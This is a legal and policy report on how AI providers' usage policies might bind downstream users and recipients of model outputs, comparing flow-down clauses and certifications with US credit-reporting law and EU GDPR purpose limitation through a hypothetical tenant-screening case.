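# Binding downstream uses of AI model outputs through certification and purpose limits

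## What it means to bind the recipient of an AI output

Companies that run large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, publish rules on what people may do with them, and a customer who breaks the rules can lose access. But much of the use is several steps removed from the company. A firm might rent the model through a cloud platform, build it into a product, and sell the product to other firms. It may also keep the model's answers and sell those. Binding downstream use means making the original rules apply to everyone in this chain, including people who never dealt with the company and people who never used the model.

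### The parties

An output's route to its recipient starts with the model provider, the company that runs the model and sets the rules for its use. Businesses usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers without a person typing anything. Each request carries an API key, which OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) defines as "a unique code used to authenticate and authorize access". The key identifies an account but not who is using it.

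Many businesses get their models from a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and offers models from several providers. The legal seller varies by model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models, while Anthropic itself sells its Claude models there, and anyone who uses Claude accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. So a customer who reaches Claude through AWS still has a contract with Anthropic. But Anthropic can see little of the traffic, because the requests go to Amazon. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, AWS also promises customers that it will not share their inputs or the model's outputs with any model provider. The report concerns Chinese firms that train their models on American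 ones, but its account of who can see what along the supply chain applies to any kind of use.

A router passes each request to one of many model providers, often whichever is cheapest or still working, and hosts no models itself. Developers like routers because they can write their software for one API instead of several. Model providers have more reason to be wary, because a router can present its own credentials instead of its customer's, and can spread one customer's requests across several providers so that none of them sees the whole pattern.

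Next comes the application maker, which builds the model into a product, and then the end user, the person or organisation that finally uses the model, either directly or inside such a product. Cloud platforms, routers, resellers and application makers are all intermediaries, since they stand between the model provider and the end user. An output recipient is anyone who obtains something the model produced. That includes end users, but it also includes a company that buys a spreadsheet of old answers. (There are also shadow APIs, which resell access without the provider's approval and do not disclose where they get it. CNAS calls them transfer stations.)

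### What a usage policy contains

A usage policy is the model provider's published list of forbidden, restricted and conditional uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts. Universal standards forbid certain uses for everyone, including weapons development, malware and unauthorised resale of access. High-risk requirements allow some uses only under certain conditions. Additional guidelines cover particular kinds of product, such as customer-facing chatbots, which must disclose that they are AI.

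Anthropic's high-risk requirements cover housing. If someone uses Claude to approve, deny or rank a rental application, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and that person stays responsible for the result. The applicant must also be told that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the human review for certain decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, but housing is not on that list, so even approving a tenant without review breaks the rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly ban automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include housing.

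OpenAI's current text took effect on 20 November 2026, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, dates Anthropic's to 12 November. In 2025, Anthropic said its high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. A software firm that sold only to landlords could have concluded that it was exempt. It would struggle to argue that now, because the requirements apply to anyone who uses the products to make such a recommendation.

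### A tenant-screening case

Suppose a model provider with a housing rule of this kind sells access through a router. A software firm buys access from the router and makes a tenant-screening product. The product sends the model an applicant's income, references and rental history, and the model returns a score with a paragraph of reasons. A property manager with a few hundred apartments subscribes and sets the product to send a rejection letter to everyone who scores below a cut-off. Nobody in the manager's office reads the reasons.

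Meanwhile, the software firm has kept every score and paragraph, and it sells them all to a data buyer. The buyer has no account with the provider or the router and has never sent a question to a model.

The property manager is an end user and is plainly breaking the housing rule, but the data buyer is only an output recipient and may not be breaking any rule.

### Controlling access and controlling use

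People who talk about "enforcing the usage policy" often conflate controlling who may query a model with controlling what anyone does with the answer. Computer scientists call the first access control and the second usage control. Akaichi and Kirrane (2022) survey the technical work on usage control in *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness*. They start from the observation that ordinary access control doesn't let data owners control how their data is used once they have granted access to it. Some of the researchers they cover call a duty a provision if the recipient must fulfil it before getting the data, and an obligation if the recipient must fulfil it afterwards. In the survey's running example, a marketing company that downloads household electricity data has an obligation to delete it within ten days.

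A usage policy contains both rules about access and obligations on how outputs are used. Anthropic forbids people it has banned from returning through a different account, and it can try to enforce that rule when they seek access. The requirement that a human review a rental decision applies after the answer has left the provider's system.

Many prohibitions fall somewhere in between, because the intended use is clear from the request. The purpose of a request for ransomware is largely obvious, and Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that may block the output. In such cases, controlling access also controls use. This works only where the misuse is visible in the prompt, which the property manager's is not.

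Use is much harder to control, partly because information is so easy to copy. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the copy problem. When someone shares a piece of information, control over its use passes to the recipient, and usually the only remaining checks on misuse are legal or social sanctions after the fact. They think that technical tools, together with law and social norms, can reduce the harm, but that the problem itself "can never truly be solved". In the tenant-screening case, the provider could have the software firm's access cut off on the day it heard about the sale, which would stop future queries but leave the stored scores and any copies in place. Some of the usage control systems that Akaichi and Kirrane review keep checking conditions while the recipient works with the data and withdraw access when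 a condition fails, but the data must stay inside a system that the owner can still reach, which rules out a spreadsheet on the data buyer's laptop.

A provider also cannot see an output's purpose at the moment of transfer. The screening product sends the same request whether a leasing agent will weigh the answer or a script will post the rejection. Anthropic's exclusions make the difficulty worse, since the high-risk requirements do not cover internal summaries or analysis that stop short of the recommendation. The same paragraph about an applicant may therefore fall inside or outside the housing rule, depending on how an office unknown to the provider uses it. CNAS sorts the signals available to companies along the chain into four groups: what a request asks for, who makes it, where on the network it comes from, and how the requester behaves over time. A provider that deals directly with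 its customer sees nearly all of these signals, but none of them would show whether a person had read the answer before the rejection letter went out.

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic addresses its policy to anyone who submits inputs, including the end users of products built on Claude. That group includes the property manager, who may never have seen the policy, but not the data buyer, which submits nothing. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owns its outputs as between itself and Anthropic, so a software firm that bought on those terms could say it was selling its own property.

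OpenAI has tried to go further in one area by forbidding the use of its outputs to train models meant as substitutes for its own. The ban also covers outputs from ordinary product use that someone later supplies for training. It clearly restricts the customer who supplies them. OpenAI cannot settle through careful drafting whether the ban also restricts a buyer who never agreed to its terms, because that depends on contract, licence and copyright law.

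### Promises that pass along the chain

Because the provider cannot watch how an output is used, it usually collects promises about the use instead. A certification is a recipient's formal statement of who it is and what it will use something for. The property manager might certify that it rents out apartments in Ohio and that a named leasing agent reviews each recommendation. The manager could still automate the rejections, but it would then have made a false statement in its own name, whereas without the certification it could have blamed the breach on ignorance.

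A flow-down clause is a contract term that requires a customer to impose the same restrictions on its own customers. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) contain a thorough one. The customer agrees to follow the terms of each model it uses, to make its own customers agree to them, and to take sole responsibility for any violation by those customers. The customer must also decide for itself whether a model is suitable for a regulated or high-risk use. If a provider changes its terms, continued use counts as acceptance, so a screening firm that last read Anthropic's policy in the summer would have accepted the November version without reading it.

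On terms like these, the promise binds the property manager, at least on paper and provided the software firm did its part. It probably doesn't bind the data buyer, because OpenRouter's clause governs how customers access and use the service and the models, and the data buyer does neither. The services agreement OpenAI used in May 2025, which it has since replaced, was worded somewhat more widely. It barred customers from letting end users use the services or their output in breach of OpenAI's policies, but a data buyer is not an end user either.

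Anthropic's commercial terms attach some financial liability to the promise. The customer must defend Anthropic, and pay any resulting award, when a third party brings a claim over a use by the customer or its users that violates the usage policy. A rejected applicant's lawsuit might well qualify. But the clause costs the customer nothing until somebody sues, and a rejected applicant can seldom know that no one read the file.

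Upward disclosure requires an intermediary to tell its supplier who the end user is and for what purpose they are using the output. Current terms contain parts of this requirement. OpenRouter may ask a customer for information and certifications that support its compliance with a model's terms, and Anthropic may ask a customer to help verify its identity and its use of the services. Both terms give the supplier a power to ask, which it will use only if it is suspicious or at least curious. CNAS observes that a router holds the data that would connect a request to the customer behind it but has no obligation to share them.

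An intermediary has decent reasons to resist a stronger duty. Trask and colleagues describe a "recursive oversight problem", in which a body that oversees the use of sensitive information becomes another party that could misuse it. A screening firm that named all its landlords to a router would be giving its customer list to a company that may also serve its competitors.

A chain of attestation joins these pieces by having each party vouch to its supplier for the next party down. The property manager certifies to the software firm that a person reviews every application. The software firm certifies to the router that it holds such a statement from each property manager and passes outputs to nobody else, and the router vouches for the software firm to the model provider. The provider would then have some assurance about a property manager it has never dealt with. The value of that assurance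 depends heavily on whether the software firm checked the statements, which it may be reluctant to do because the property managers are its customers.

Other industries have used versions of this arrangement for decades. In US credit reporting, a business that wants a consumer report must identify itself to the reporting agency and certify a purpose that the law permits. European data protection law limits use even when the recipient has signed nothing. An organisation that holds personal data collected for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one, whatever its contracts allow. Banking rules require firms to check on their customers by identifying them, understanding their business and monitoring their conduct, and set out when one firm may rely on another's checks.

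## Certified purposes in US consumer reporting

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 controls who may obtain a report on an American's finances or character, and what they may do with it. Consumer reporting agencies compile these reports. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion cover the whole country, and others specialise in screening tenants or job applicants. Lenders, insurers, employers and landlords buy the reports to decide whom to accept.

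Congress passed the Act partly because the reports were so easy to get. A television reporter, using the name of an invented company and pretending to offer people credit, had requested reports from 20 credit bureaus and received ten. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Act alongside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), recounts the episode in an advisory opinion in the Federal Register (2022).

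### A closed list of purposes

Section 604 of the Act, which TransUnion's *Permissible Purpose* reproduces, lets an agency supply a report "under the following circumstances and no other". These permissible purposes include lending to, employing or insuring the person the report concerns, and deciding on a government licence or benefit that depends by law on their finances. An agency may also answer a court order or a request from a child-support office, or follow the person's written instructions. The loosest purpose is a "legitimate business need" in connection with a transaction the consumer started, which would cover a landlord checking an applicant.

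The Act allows only the uses it lists, so a use that nobody thought of in advance is unlawful until Congress adds it. The list does not include marketing, except for firm offers of credit or insurance. In 2011 the credit reporting agency Teletrack agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle FTC charges that it had sold report information for marketing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies mostly take the opposite approach, naming the uses they forbid or restrict and allowing the rest.

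An employer has to certify more than a lender does. It must certify that it has told the applicant about the report, in a document used only for that purpose, and that the applicant has agreed in writing. It must also certify that it will give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. So a certification can cover how the recipient treats a third person, as a property manager's promise of human review would.

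At first the list of permissible purposes bound only the agencies. In 1996 Congress added section 604(f), which forbids any person to obtain or use a consumer report unless the person has a permissible purpose and has certified it to the agency. The prohibition applies whether or not the person signed a contract.

### What the buyer certifies and what the agency checks

Section 607(a), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Compliance procedures*, requires a prospective user to identify itself, certify the purposes for which it wants the information, and certify that it will use the information for no other purpose. Before supplying a new user, the agency must make "a reasonable effort" to verify the user's identity and certified uses. The agency must refuse to supply a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the user will use it for a purpose outside the list.

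*40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011) gives FTC staff's views on what counts as reasonable verification. A consumer reporting agency might visit the user's premises, call its references or look it up in licensing records, and it should check the application for contradictions. How much checking is reasonable depends on the circumstances.

The staff also say that a lender can give one blanket certification, since it nearly always has a permissible purpose, unless the agency has reason to doubt it. A lawyer or private investigator must certify each request separately, because they may want some reports for lawful purposes and others for unlawful ones. A user must list the purposes it actually has, not every purpose in the statute, and promise to share the report only with the person it concerns or another party with the same purpose in the same transaction.

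If an agency begins to doubt a user, the staff expect it to do more, perhaps by requiring a certification for every report or by auditing the user. The agency must stop supplying reports to anyone who orders them for impermissible purposes.

### The resale rule

Consumer reports often reach their users through a reseller, just as a model's answers often come through a router or an application maker. The FTC settled with several resellers in 1993 and 1994, and in 1996 Congress wrote a rule specifically for them, section 607(e).

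Suppose a screening company buys reports from Equifax and resells them to a property manager. Before obtaining a report, the company must legally tell Equifax who the end user is and each permissible purpose for which that end user will receive the report. This information must reach the agency that originally supplied the report, no matter how many firms are in between.

The screening company must also have reasonable procedures to ensure that it resells only for permissible purposes. If it sells to a firm that will pass the report on again, it must require that firm to identify each end user, certify each purpose, and certify that there will be no other use. Before reselling, the company must make reasonable efforts to verify these statements. (The rule exempts some federal agencies that are vetting people for access to classified information.)

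The rule covers the resale of "any information in the report" as well as the whole report, so a reseller can't avoid it by copying a debt or an old address into its own product.

According to the FTC staff, a consumer reporting agency such as Equifax also has duties when it relies on a reseller to check end users. It must have procedures to ensure that the reseller does so, and it must obtain enough information about the end user to investigate for itself and, if necessary, have the end user's access cut off.

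The names also help consumers detect misuse. When consumers ask to see their files, the agency must tell them who obtained a report on them in the past year, or in the past two years if the report was for employment. The U.S. Code expressly includes the end users whom resellers have identified. A woman who has never applied for an apartment in Ohio can discover that an Ohio landlord bought her report, and she has a stronger motive to complain than anyone in the supply chain.

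The software firm in the tenant-screening case might itself be a consumer reporting agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), filed against the people-search site Spokeo, quotes the definition. It covers anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply consumer reports to others. The software firm appears to do much the same when it evaluates applicants' income and rental history and sells the result to landlords. If the definition fits, the firm may not sell its stored scores to the data buyer unless the buyer has a permissible purpose, and the buyer breaks the law by obtaining them without one. The Act would then bind the data buyer, which the model provider's terms probably do not bind.

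### Penalties

Anyone who knowingly and willfully obtains consumer information from an agency under false pretences commits a crime and can be sent to prison. An agency's officers and employees also face criminal liability if they knowingly and willfully give information from its files to an unauthorised person. Consumers can sue a user who willfully or negligently obtains or uses a report without a permissible purpose. Agencies must send users a notice of their duties, and the CFPB's *Notice of User Responsibilities* mentions criminal prosecution for false pretences.

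The FTC can seek civil penalties under the Act for knowing violations that form a pattern. Before 1996 it could not seek any civil penalties under the Act. The maximum was $2,500 per violation from 1996 and $3,500 from 2009.

### Fraudsters with paperwork: ChoicePoint

ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, had more than 50,000 subscribers, including landlords, banks and private investigators. To subscribe, a business had to submit documents showing that it was legitimate and had a lawful purpose. ChoicePoint approved fraudsters who submitted false documents.

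The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) alleges that ChoicePoint accepted papers showing that an applicant's company was suspended or inactive, commercial mail drops as business addresses, and forms on which applicants had left out their own last names. According to the complaint, ChoicePoint also overlooked that several supposedly separate businesses applied from the same fax numbers. It allegedly kept supplying one subscriber whose telephone had been disconnected and who paid only in money orders, and it did not tighten its procedures even after law enforcement subpoenas between 2001 and 2005 had alerted it to fraudulent accounts.

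The affair became public partly because of another law. In February 2005, as California required, ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that it might have disclosed their information to people with no lawful purpose. Later notices brought the total to 163,000 people across the country. The complaint counts nearly 10,000 credit reports among the disclosures and at least 800 resulting cases of identity theft. (A footnote to a later FTC statement speaks of 160,000 credit reports, which seems to confuse reports with people.)

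ChoicePoint had told the public that every customer completed "a rigorous credentialing process". In January 2006 it settled with the FTC without admitting a violation, agreeing to pay $5 million in redress for consumers and $10 million in civil penalties, then the largest in the FTC's history. The order also required ChoicePoint to visit the premises of certain customers, audit how subscribers used consumer reports, and get an independent security audit every two years until 2026.

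In the government's view, ChoicePoint had broken the law by failing to make reasonable efforts to detect the fraudsters' lies, so it could not use those lies as a defence.

### Honest customers with weak passwords: the 2011 resellers

SettlementOne, ACRAnet and Statewide Credit Services bought reports from all three national agencies, merged them into a "trimerge" report, and sold it through online portals. Each client received a user name and password. Many clients may have been who they claimed to be and had the purposes they certified.

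According to the FTC, the resellers let clients without basic protections, such as firewalls and updated antivirus software, use the portals. Hackers got in through the clients' networks and viewed more than 1,800 reports. The resellers did not make reasonable efforts to prevent further breaches even after learning of these.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Orders To Aid Public Comment* (2011) says that the complaints alleged breaches of the permissible-purpose and resale rules as well as data-security rules. A hacker has no permissible purpose, so a consumer reporting agency with weak security can violate the Act even if no customer lied to it. Section 607(e) would have required the resellers to tell Equifax their clients' names, but those names could have been accurate even while hackers were using the clients' accounts, because the password, like an API key, identified the account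 and not the person using it.

Four commissioners complained that the resellers had treated their duties as "a paper exercise" and had reviewed clients' security only cursorily. They said these were the first cases in which the FTC had held resellers responsible for downstream data-protection failures. The FTC imposed no civil penalties, but the four warned that they would call for them in future. The final orders, which the FTC approved in August 2011, required audits for 20 years.

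### What a disclaimer is worth

People-search sites compile profiles of individuals from public records and other sources and sell them. If a profile counts as a consumer report, the site needs to know who each customer is and why they want it, which is hard to do while selling to anyone with a credit card. Several sites have instead told customers not to use the profiles for screening.

The clearest case is Spokeo, which from 2008 sold profiles to recruiters and background screeners, some through high-volume API contracts. It bought thousands of advertising keywords, including terms about employment background checks, and its home page had a tab for recruiters with the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume". In 2010 it changed its terms of service to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use its data for purposes the Act covers. But according to the U.S.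 Department of Justice, it did not cut off its existing recruiters and API customers or make sure they had stopped using the data for those purposes. The government also alleged that it lacked the procedures section 607(a) requires. Spokeo paid $800,000 in a settlement the FTC announced in 2012.

Filiquarian sold a 99-cent phone app for searching criminal records. It advertised the app with the question "Are you hiring somebody", but stated in a disclaimer that the reports were not for employment screening and that anyone who used them that way was solely responsible for complying with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The FTC took the view that the disclaimer did not avoid liability, because Filiquarian advertised the reports for hiring and expected customers to use them for it. The FTC also charged Choice Level, the related company that supplied the records. OpenRouter's terms resemble Filiquarian's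 disclaimer in that they make the customer solely responsible for violations by its own customers.

The FTC's *Background screening reports and the FCRA* (2013) repeats a warning the agency sent to the developers of six apps in 2012. If a seller has reason to believe that customers are using its reports for employment or another purpose covered by the FCRA, both the seller and those customers must comply with the act, regardless of any statements on the seller's website.

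TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate had disclaimers too, but the FTC alleged that they bought search keywords such as "best background check for landlords". In 2023 they agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle charges that included deceiving customers about whether people had criminal records. Instant Checkmate had already settled FTC charges in 2014, including a charge that it failed to check that its users had permissible reasons.

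A disclaimer does very little to protect a seller whose own marketing contradicts it, but it may do more for a seller whose marketing doesn't mention the disclaimed uses. After Spokeo's settlement with the FTC, the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the FTC would have "a tougher time" without evidence that a broker had targeted employers. A separate settlement in a private lawsuit, *Robins v. Spokeo* (2019), requires most of Spokeo's public web pages to carry a notice that it is not a consumer reporting agency. The notice might deter honest landlords, but it doesn't identify those who ignore it.

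### The rules since 2022

In a July 2022 advisory opinion on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the CFPB said that an agency that matched records by name alone could supply reports on people the customer had never asked about and had no permissible purpose to investigate. Warning the customer that a record might belong to someone else would not cure this. The CFPB also interpreted section 604(f) as a strict prohibition on users, so a reasonable but mistaken belief in a permissible purpose would be no defence. In 2018, for example, State Farm Bank had settled CFPB allegations that its agents sometimes obtained reports on the wrong people after mistyping an applicant's details or picking the wrong name from a list.

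On 12 May 2025 the CFPB announced that it was withdrawing 67 guidance documents, including the opinion (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

The withdrawal has limited effect because the statute itself contains the closed list, the certifications and the resale rule. The FTC had also taken its position on people-search disclaimers years before the opinion. But the strict reading of section 604(f) has lost official support. Some courts have excused users who reasonably believed they had a permissible purpose, while a federal court in Alabama held in 2018 that the section contains no such excuse.

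The CFPB also proposed a rule in 2024 that would have brought many more data brokers under the Act, but withdrew it in 2025. Whether the Act covers a people-search site therefore still depends largely on what the authorities can prove about the site's customers and marketing.

### Which parts do the work

The cases are an imperfect guide because they show only the failures that came to light, and there are few of them. The FTC brought 87 actions in its first 40 years of enforcing the Act, and some of those were not about permissible purpose.

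A signature alone evidently stops few liars, since ChoicePoint's fraudsters completed the forms. But a specific statement gives the seller something to compare with the customer's later behaviour. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one ChoicePoint subscriber claimed to lease apartments and then, in a fairly short time, ordered far more reports than it had apartments. The discrepancy was visible only because the application had asked for the number of units, not just a promise to obey the law.

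The duty to verify is probably the most effective requirement, because it falls on a company that regulators can find. ChoicePoint was easier to sue than the fraudsters, who used mail drops and other people's credit cards, and its settlement required it to check customers in ways it had apparently neglected. Without that duty, a seller could keep accepting false certifications and defend itself by saying it had believed them.

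Even good verification mostly happens before the buyer receives the report. In 2020 a mortgage broker settled FTC allegations that it had responded to a customer's bad online review by posting details from that customer's consumer report. A site visit would have found a real mortgage broker with a good reason to buy reports. The broker's promise not to use reports for any other purpose made the posting unlawful but did not prevent it. An audit might also have missed the misuse, since the broker's orders would have looked normal.

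Upward disclosure is harder to assess. It should help an original agency trace and cut off a bad end user, and it gives consumers names they could not otherwise learn. But the original agency did not catch a false purpose in any of these cases because a reseller had disclosed an end user's name. The 2011 breaches also show that someone other than the correctly named end user can be reading the report.

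The penalties are modest compared with the theoretical maximum. If each of the nearly 10,000 credit reports in the ChoicePoint case had counted as one violation, the maximum would have been almost $25 million, but the company paid $10 million. Instant Checkmate faced a second case nine years after its first settlement, which suggests that a people-search business can survive being caught once. Its customers pay for quick, unlimited searches, and requiring each of them to certify a purpose would threaten that product.

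The closed list of permitted purposes makes the other duties enforceable, because an agency can't verify a purpose unless the law defines which purposes count. But the list applies only to consumer reports, and whether a profile is a consumer report depends largely on how someone uses it or expects it to be used. A site that never mentions tenants or jobs, and never asks customers why they want a profile, may therefore stay outside the Act even while landlords use it to screen applicants.

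## Purpose limitation in European data protection law

Unlike the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers information according to its use, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. With a few exceptions, such as purely household use, it applies to anything an organisation does with that data. For example, it covers a landlord's computer file on an applicant even if the landlord never uses the file to choose a tenant.

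Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 5(1)(b) requires it to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. The law provides no list of purposes to choose from, so a letting agency writes its own, perhaps "to decide whether to offer you this flat", and tells applicants what it is when it collects their papers.

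A vague purpose would permit almost any use of data. In *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough, because it describes a method and would not let customers foresee what a company would do with their data.

A European controller makes its own assessment of the purpose and must be able to defend that assessment if a regulator asks. Usually nobody checks the purpose in advance, unlike in American credit reporting.

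### The compatibility test

A controller may use personal data for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists five factors for the controller to weigh in judging compatibility and lets it consider others. The controller can skip this test if the people concerned consent, or if a law authorises the new use to protect an important public interest. Reuse for scientific research, statistics or public archives also gets favourable treatment, provided the controller has safeguards.

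Suppose a letting agency in Cologne has kept four years of rental applications and a record of which tenants paid on time. It wants to train a scoring model on this data and sell the scores to other agencies.

The Cologne agency must first consider any link between the old purpose and the new one. In 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, asked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link in a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer records into a test database. The agency can argue that there is a link, since both purposes concern whether tenants pay their rent. But it collected the payslips to decide about one applicant and one flat, and would now be using them to build a product for assessing other people.

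The context of collection counts against the agency. Applicants hand over payslips because they won't get a flat otherwise, and most presumably expect the agency to throw the papers away. Funta and Kohlenz give a milder example, in which a shop collects addresses to deliver goods and later trains a recommender system on them. They consider this a new purpose even though the addresses haven't changed.

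Article 6(4) also lists the nature of the data as a factor, particularly whether it falls into a sensitive category such as health, religion or criminal convictions. A German payslip shows church tax, which often reveals the employee's religion.

The agency must then consider the consequences for the people in its files. Some of them may apply for another flat and be judged by a score that their own records helped to produce. Most will notice nothing, because the model mainly affects future applicants. Those applicants are not in the files, and Article 6(4) doesn't require the agency to consider them. This is a serious omission in a test that regulators now have to apply to AI.

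Finally, there are safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. The agency could pseudonymise its records and delete the church tax data. This would strengthen its case, but its applicants still wouldn't have expected to help build a commercial product.

The agency would probably fail. It would have a better chance if it used pseudonymised files only to check whether its own staff had treated applicants consistently. Neither result is certain, because the GDPR doesn't assign weights to the factors. Funta and Kohlenz would also have the agency assess training, validation and application separately, since each stage may introduce a new purpose.

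If the reuse passes, the agency must tell the applicants about the new purpose before starting. If the reuse fails, the agency can ask the applicants for consent, but those it rejected have little reason to agree.

### How the limit travels

The GDPR calls a firm that handles personal data on a controller's behalf a processor. If the Cologne agency uses a software firm's screening product, Article 28 requires a contract that confines the firm to the agency's documented instructions. The firm needs the agency's written authorisation before it brings in a sub-processor, such as a cloud platform. It must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor by contract, and it remains fully liable to the agency for the sub-processor's failures. The agency may also audit the firm. If the firm trains its own model on the files against the agency's instructions, the GDPR treats it as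 a controller for that use, and the firm itself must justify the training.

The law requires this flow-down clause, but it doesn't require OpenRouter's. The law's restrictions follow the applicants' files from the agency that holds them to the software firm, the router and the model provider, whereas a usage policy's restrictions follow the answers from the model provider back to the agency.

A company that acquires the data for its own purposes is a separate controller. The agency must justify the sale as a further use, and the buyer needs its own lawful purpose from the day it receives the data, even if it has signed nothing. This requirement would apply to the data buyer in the tenant-screening case if the scores were about European applicants and the GDPR applied to the buyer. The buyer would normally have to tell the applicants within a month that it had their data and where the data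 came from.

Article 19 requires a controller that corrects, erases or restricts someone's data to tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The controller must also identify the recipients to the person on request. This works only if the controller knows who has the data, and recipients learn that a record has changed but not what the original purpose was. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice held that people who ask where their data went are generally entitled to the recipients' actual names. As in American credit reporting, the person described may be the first to notice a recipient that shouldn't have the data.

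### Rights under a contract someone else signed

A German regulator has little power over a software firm in Texas. The GDPR therefore restricts transfers of personal data to countries that the European Commission has not found to protect it adequately. Exporters often rely on standard contractual clauses, a ready-made contract whose current version the Commission adopted in 2021. The parties may add terms that do not contradict the clauses.

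When both parties are controllers, an annex states the purposes of the transfer, and the importer may use the data only for those purposes, except with consent, for legal claims or to protect someone's vital interests. This is stricter than the compatibility test, because a compatible purpose isn't enough. The importer may not pass the data to anyone else outside the EU unless that party agrees to the clauses or another listed condition applies, such as an equally protective contract. An importer that is only a processor also needs the exporter's instructions to pass the data on.

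Contracts normally give rights only to their parties, but these clauses let the people described in the data enforce most of the terms against the exporter or the importer. They can ask for a copy of the clauses, claim compensation, and usually sue in the EU country where they live. An applicant in Cologne could sue the Texan firm in a German court for selling her file, even though she had never seen the contract, but she might find it harder to collect the damages in Texas.

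The clauses don't bind a later buyer that never agreed to them, although the data subject could sue the firm that passed on the file. A usage policy could create a similar right, for instance by letting rejected tenants enforce the human-review rule against a landlord who ignored it.

### What regulators have done

A breach of purpose limitation can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most penalties are much smaller. Belgium's data protection authority fined a mayor €2,000 in 2019 for sending election messages to people whose email addresses he had obtained in a planning matter. Hungary's authority fined Digi 100 million forints over its test database. The Court of Justice later held that copying the records could be compatible with the original purpose, but that Digi could not keep the copy longer than it needed for testing and repairs.

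Regulators often penalise several breaches together, which makes it hard to tell how much of a fine is for breaching purpose limitation. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist and, unusually, gave a breakdown. It attributed €750,000 to the failure to specify the list's purpose in advance.

Those organisations misused records they already held. Clearview AI, an American company, was more like an output recipient. It copied billions of photographs from the web to build a facial-recognition service, although the people in them had posted the pictures for different reasons. Italy fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, citing purpose limitation among other breaches. France fined it the same amount that year and demanded another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying. Large fines evidently have little effect on a recipient with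 no business in Europe.

*Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, lists a record fine in 2026 against a Microsoft subsidiary over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr. Microsoft doesn't run Grindr, so this looks like another case against a recipient of data, though it may not concern purpose limitation.

These decisions are too few to show how often the violator was a downstream recipient. The best-known public list of fines, maintained by the law firm CMS, doesn't help much either, because it groups purpose limitation with the GDPR's other general principles. The most famous misuse by a recipient, Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook profiles, happened before the GDPR applied.

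### Where personal data ends

Purpose limitation applies only to personal data, so it doesn't cover anonymous data or outputs that describe no one. It covers a tenant's score, for example, but usually not a piece of ransomware. European data protection law could therefore enforce only a fraction of a typical usage policy, however well regulators applied it.

Data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Whether data meet this test can depend on whose means count, a question the Court of Justice addressed in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had never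 told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled the EDPS's decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU set that judgment aside. It explained in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. The same comments could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the people who wrote them. But the SRB's duty to inform those people depended on whether the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them, so it had to tell them about Deloitte either way. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

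It seems to follow that a sender must still justify the transfer, while a recipient that cannot identify anyone may reuse the data for any purpose. If that recipient passes the data to someone who can identify the people, the data are personal data again for the new recipient.

AI models raise a similar problem, because they may retain information about the people in their training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them by querying it, is insignificant. A company that deploys another developer's non-anonymous model should make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully.

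If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, even if the developer broke the law in training it. So if the Cologne agency trained an anonymous model for an incompatible purpose and sold it, the buyer would have no obligations under the GDPR merely for holding it. The GDPR would apply if the buyer ran the model on real applicants. Regulators could still punish the agency for the training, and might order it to delete the model. The Board's opinion does not cover the compatibility test.

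### The Digital Omnibus

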